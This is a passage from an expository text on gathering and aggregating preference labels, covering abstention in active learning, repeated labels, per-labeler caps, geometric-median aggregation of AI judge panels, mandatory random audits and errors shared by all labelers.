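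Repeating a question often doesn't help, because a person who skipped it once will skip it again. *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) considers this case and counts every skip against the budget. Its algorithms learn the labels and the skipping pattern together, and choose questions that should be informative about both. The paper proves that the algorithms achieve at least 63% of the best possible value on a measure of how far the answers and skips narrow down the hypotheses.

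Nguyen and colleagues tested the algorithms on sorting newsgroup posts by topic, with up to 300 questions. When labelers skipped posts on unrelated topics, the algorithms beat the standard methods once those posts made up more than 40% of the total. When labelers skipped hard posts, the algorithms helped only at skip rates of 20% to 40%. They did much better if they started with a good estimate of who skips what, which a company could get from its past logs. Since annotators tend to skip hard questions, the result for hard posts is probably more relevant.

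Robinson and colleagues propose a simpler remedy: multiplying the value of each question by an optimistic estimate of its chance of getting an answer. This reduced the harm from missing labels in many of their experiments and improved predictions on data from an online shop, but some biased patterns of nonresponse remained harmful. They distinguish the loss of training examples from the imbalance in those that remain. Asking fewer questions that people ignore reduces the first problem but can make the second worse, because the system stops asking about those topics.

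### More labelers and more judges

On a fixed budget, asking several people about each pair can provide less information than labeling more pairs once. Suppose that labelers err independently 20% of the time and a developer can afford 3,000 labels. Labeling 3,000 pairs once is equivalent to having at most 1,080 clean labels. Labeling 1,000 pairs three times and keeping the majority's choice reduces the error rate to 10.4%, but is equivalent to having at most 627 clean labels. Keeping all three votes avoids most of this loss. Repeated labels are more useful for finding unreliable labelers, or when writing the outputs costs more than judging them.

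Limiting each person's share of the labels protects against a different error, in which a few people have too much influence. If 70% of the labels on a question would honestly favor A, an attacker must flip more than 20% of all the labels to change the majority. With a cap of 1% of the labels per person, that takes at least 21 people working together. One person could get around the cap with fake accounts, so it requires identity checks. The cap also discards genuine labels when only a few experts can judge a topic. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the median of separately estimated rewards for a similar purpose.

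The same questions arise with panels of AI judges. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) replace the average of the judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. If three judges give 3, 3 and 0, the average is 2 and the geometric median is 3. When judges score several qualities of each answer, the geometric median also gives less weight to a judge whose combination of scores is unusual, even if each score is plausible on its own.

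One study tested 13 AI judges on three datasets and replaced some of their scores with false ones. When 30% of the scores in a three-judge panel on HelpSteer2 were replaced with random mixtures of the highest and lowest values, the typical error was 1.45 with the average and 1.18 with the geometric median, or about 19% less. The geometric median was up to 6.4% worse than the average without added errors, and slightly worse when the added errors were unbiased. It therefore helps protect against judges that are badly wrong in one direction.

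Some of the corruption that the method guards against begins as missing data. When a judge refuses to answer or its output is unreadable, the software records zeros. This happened in 33% of cases for the smallest judge on one dataset. The software can detect that a score is missing, so it could leave the entry blank. In the most extreme test, false scores fell far outside the 0-to-4 rating scale. At a corruption rate of 40%, the error was about 4,951 with the average and 9.2 with the geometric median. Both results are useless on that scale, and rejecting impossible scores would have prevented most of the damage.

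With three judges, the geometric median fails when two are corrupted in the same way. If each score has an independent 30% chance of corruption, at least two are corrupted in 22% of cases. Shared errors make the panel weaker still. If the judges' errors have correlation γ, N judges are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. Acharya and colleagues found that judges tended to be close to the reference score on the same answers, with correlations of about 0.5. Three judges are then worth 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only two.

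### Questions that a random sample must answer

Collecting more voluntary answers doesn't correct a bias in who volunteers. Suppose a service asks 10,000 people to compare A and B, and 60% of them prefer A. If people who prefer A answer 20% of the time and those who prefer B answer 60% of the time, the log contains 1,200 votes for A and 2,400 for B. From these votes and the response rate alone, a developer can conclude only that between 12% and 76% of the people asked prefer A.

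In a mandatory audit, the developer picks some people at random and follows up until they answer. If 500 people are picked and all answer honestly, the estimate is 60%, with a standard error of about 2 points. These 500 labels are more useful than the 3,600 voluntary ones. If only 90% of the sample answers, the possible range is 10 points wide, still far narrower than the 64 points for the voluntary labels.

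The audit also sets an observation floor by giving every label at least a 5% chance of being recorded, whatever the answer. If the developer mixes the audit labels with the rest, a floor this low gives little protection, because selective missingness can still shift the gap by up to 3.0. The developer should therefore mark the audit labels and analyze them separately. Comparing them with the voluntary labels shows how much selection has shifted the gap, here by −1.10, and the same correction may work for similar questions.

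An audit can turn missing labels into corrupted ones if reluctant people guess. In the example, 64% of people would not have answered voluntarily. If a share g of them guesses at random when forced to choose, the audit records 60% − 16% × g for A, so A keeps its majority as long as g is below 62.5%. Requiring a response but accepting "no preference" should reduce guessing. The Yahoo music ratings described earlier show that a random sample can reveal selection bias, but none of the experiments in this section tested mandatory audits on preference labels.

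### Errors that everyone shares

Most of these designs fail when everyone makes the same mistake. If each labeler has a 60% chance of choosing a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one because the long answer looks thorough, a majority of 101 labelers will be wrong 98% of the time. Capping each person's labels doesn't help, since no single person causes the error. A geometric median of AI judges that share this bias also favors the wrong answer.

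When labelers favor longer answers and only 40% of their labels are correct, cleaning can make the data worse. A committee of reward models with the same bias will flag the correct labels, and removing them leaves only wrong ones. Mandatory audits and propensity weighting recover the missing choices people would have made, but those choices would also be wrong. A skip option doesn't help either, because it works only if labelers doubt their choices, and these labelers feel confident.

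Check questions help if their answers come from evidence the labelers did not use, such as a calculation, a source document or an expert with more time. A developer who checked 50 pairs this way would expect to find about 30 errors.
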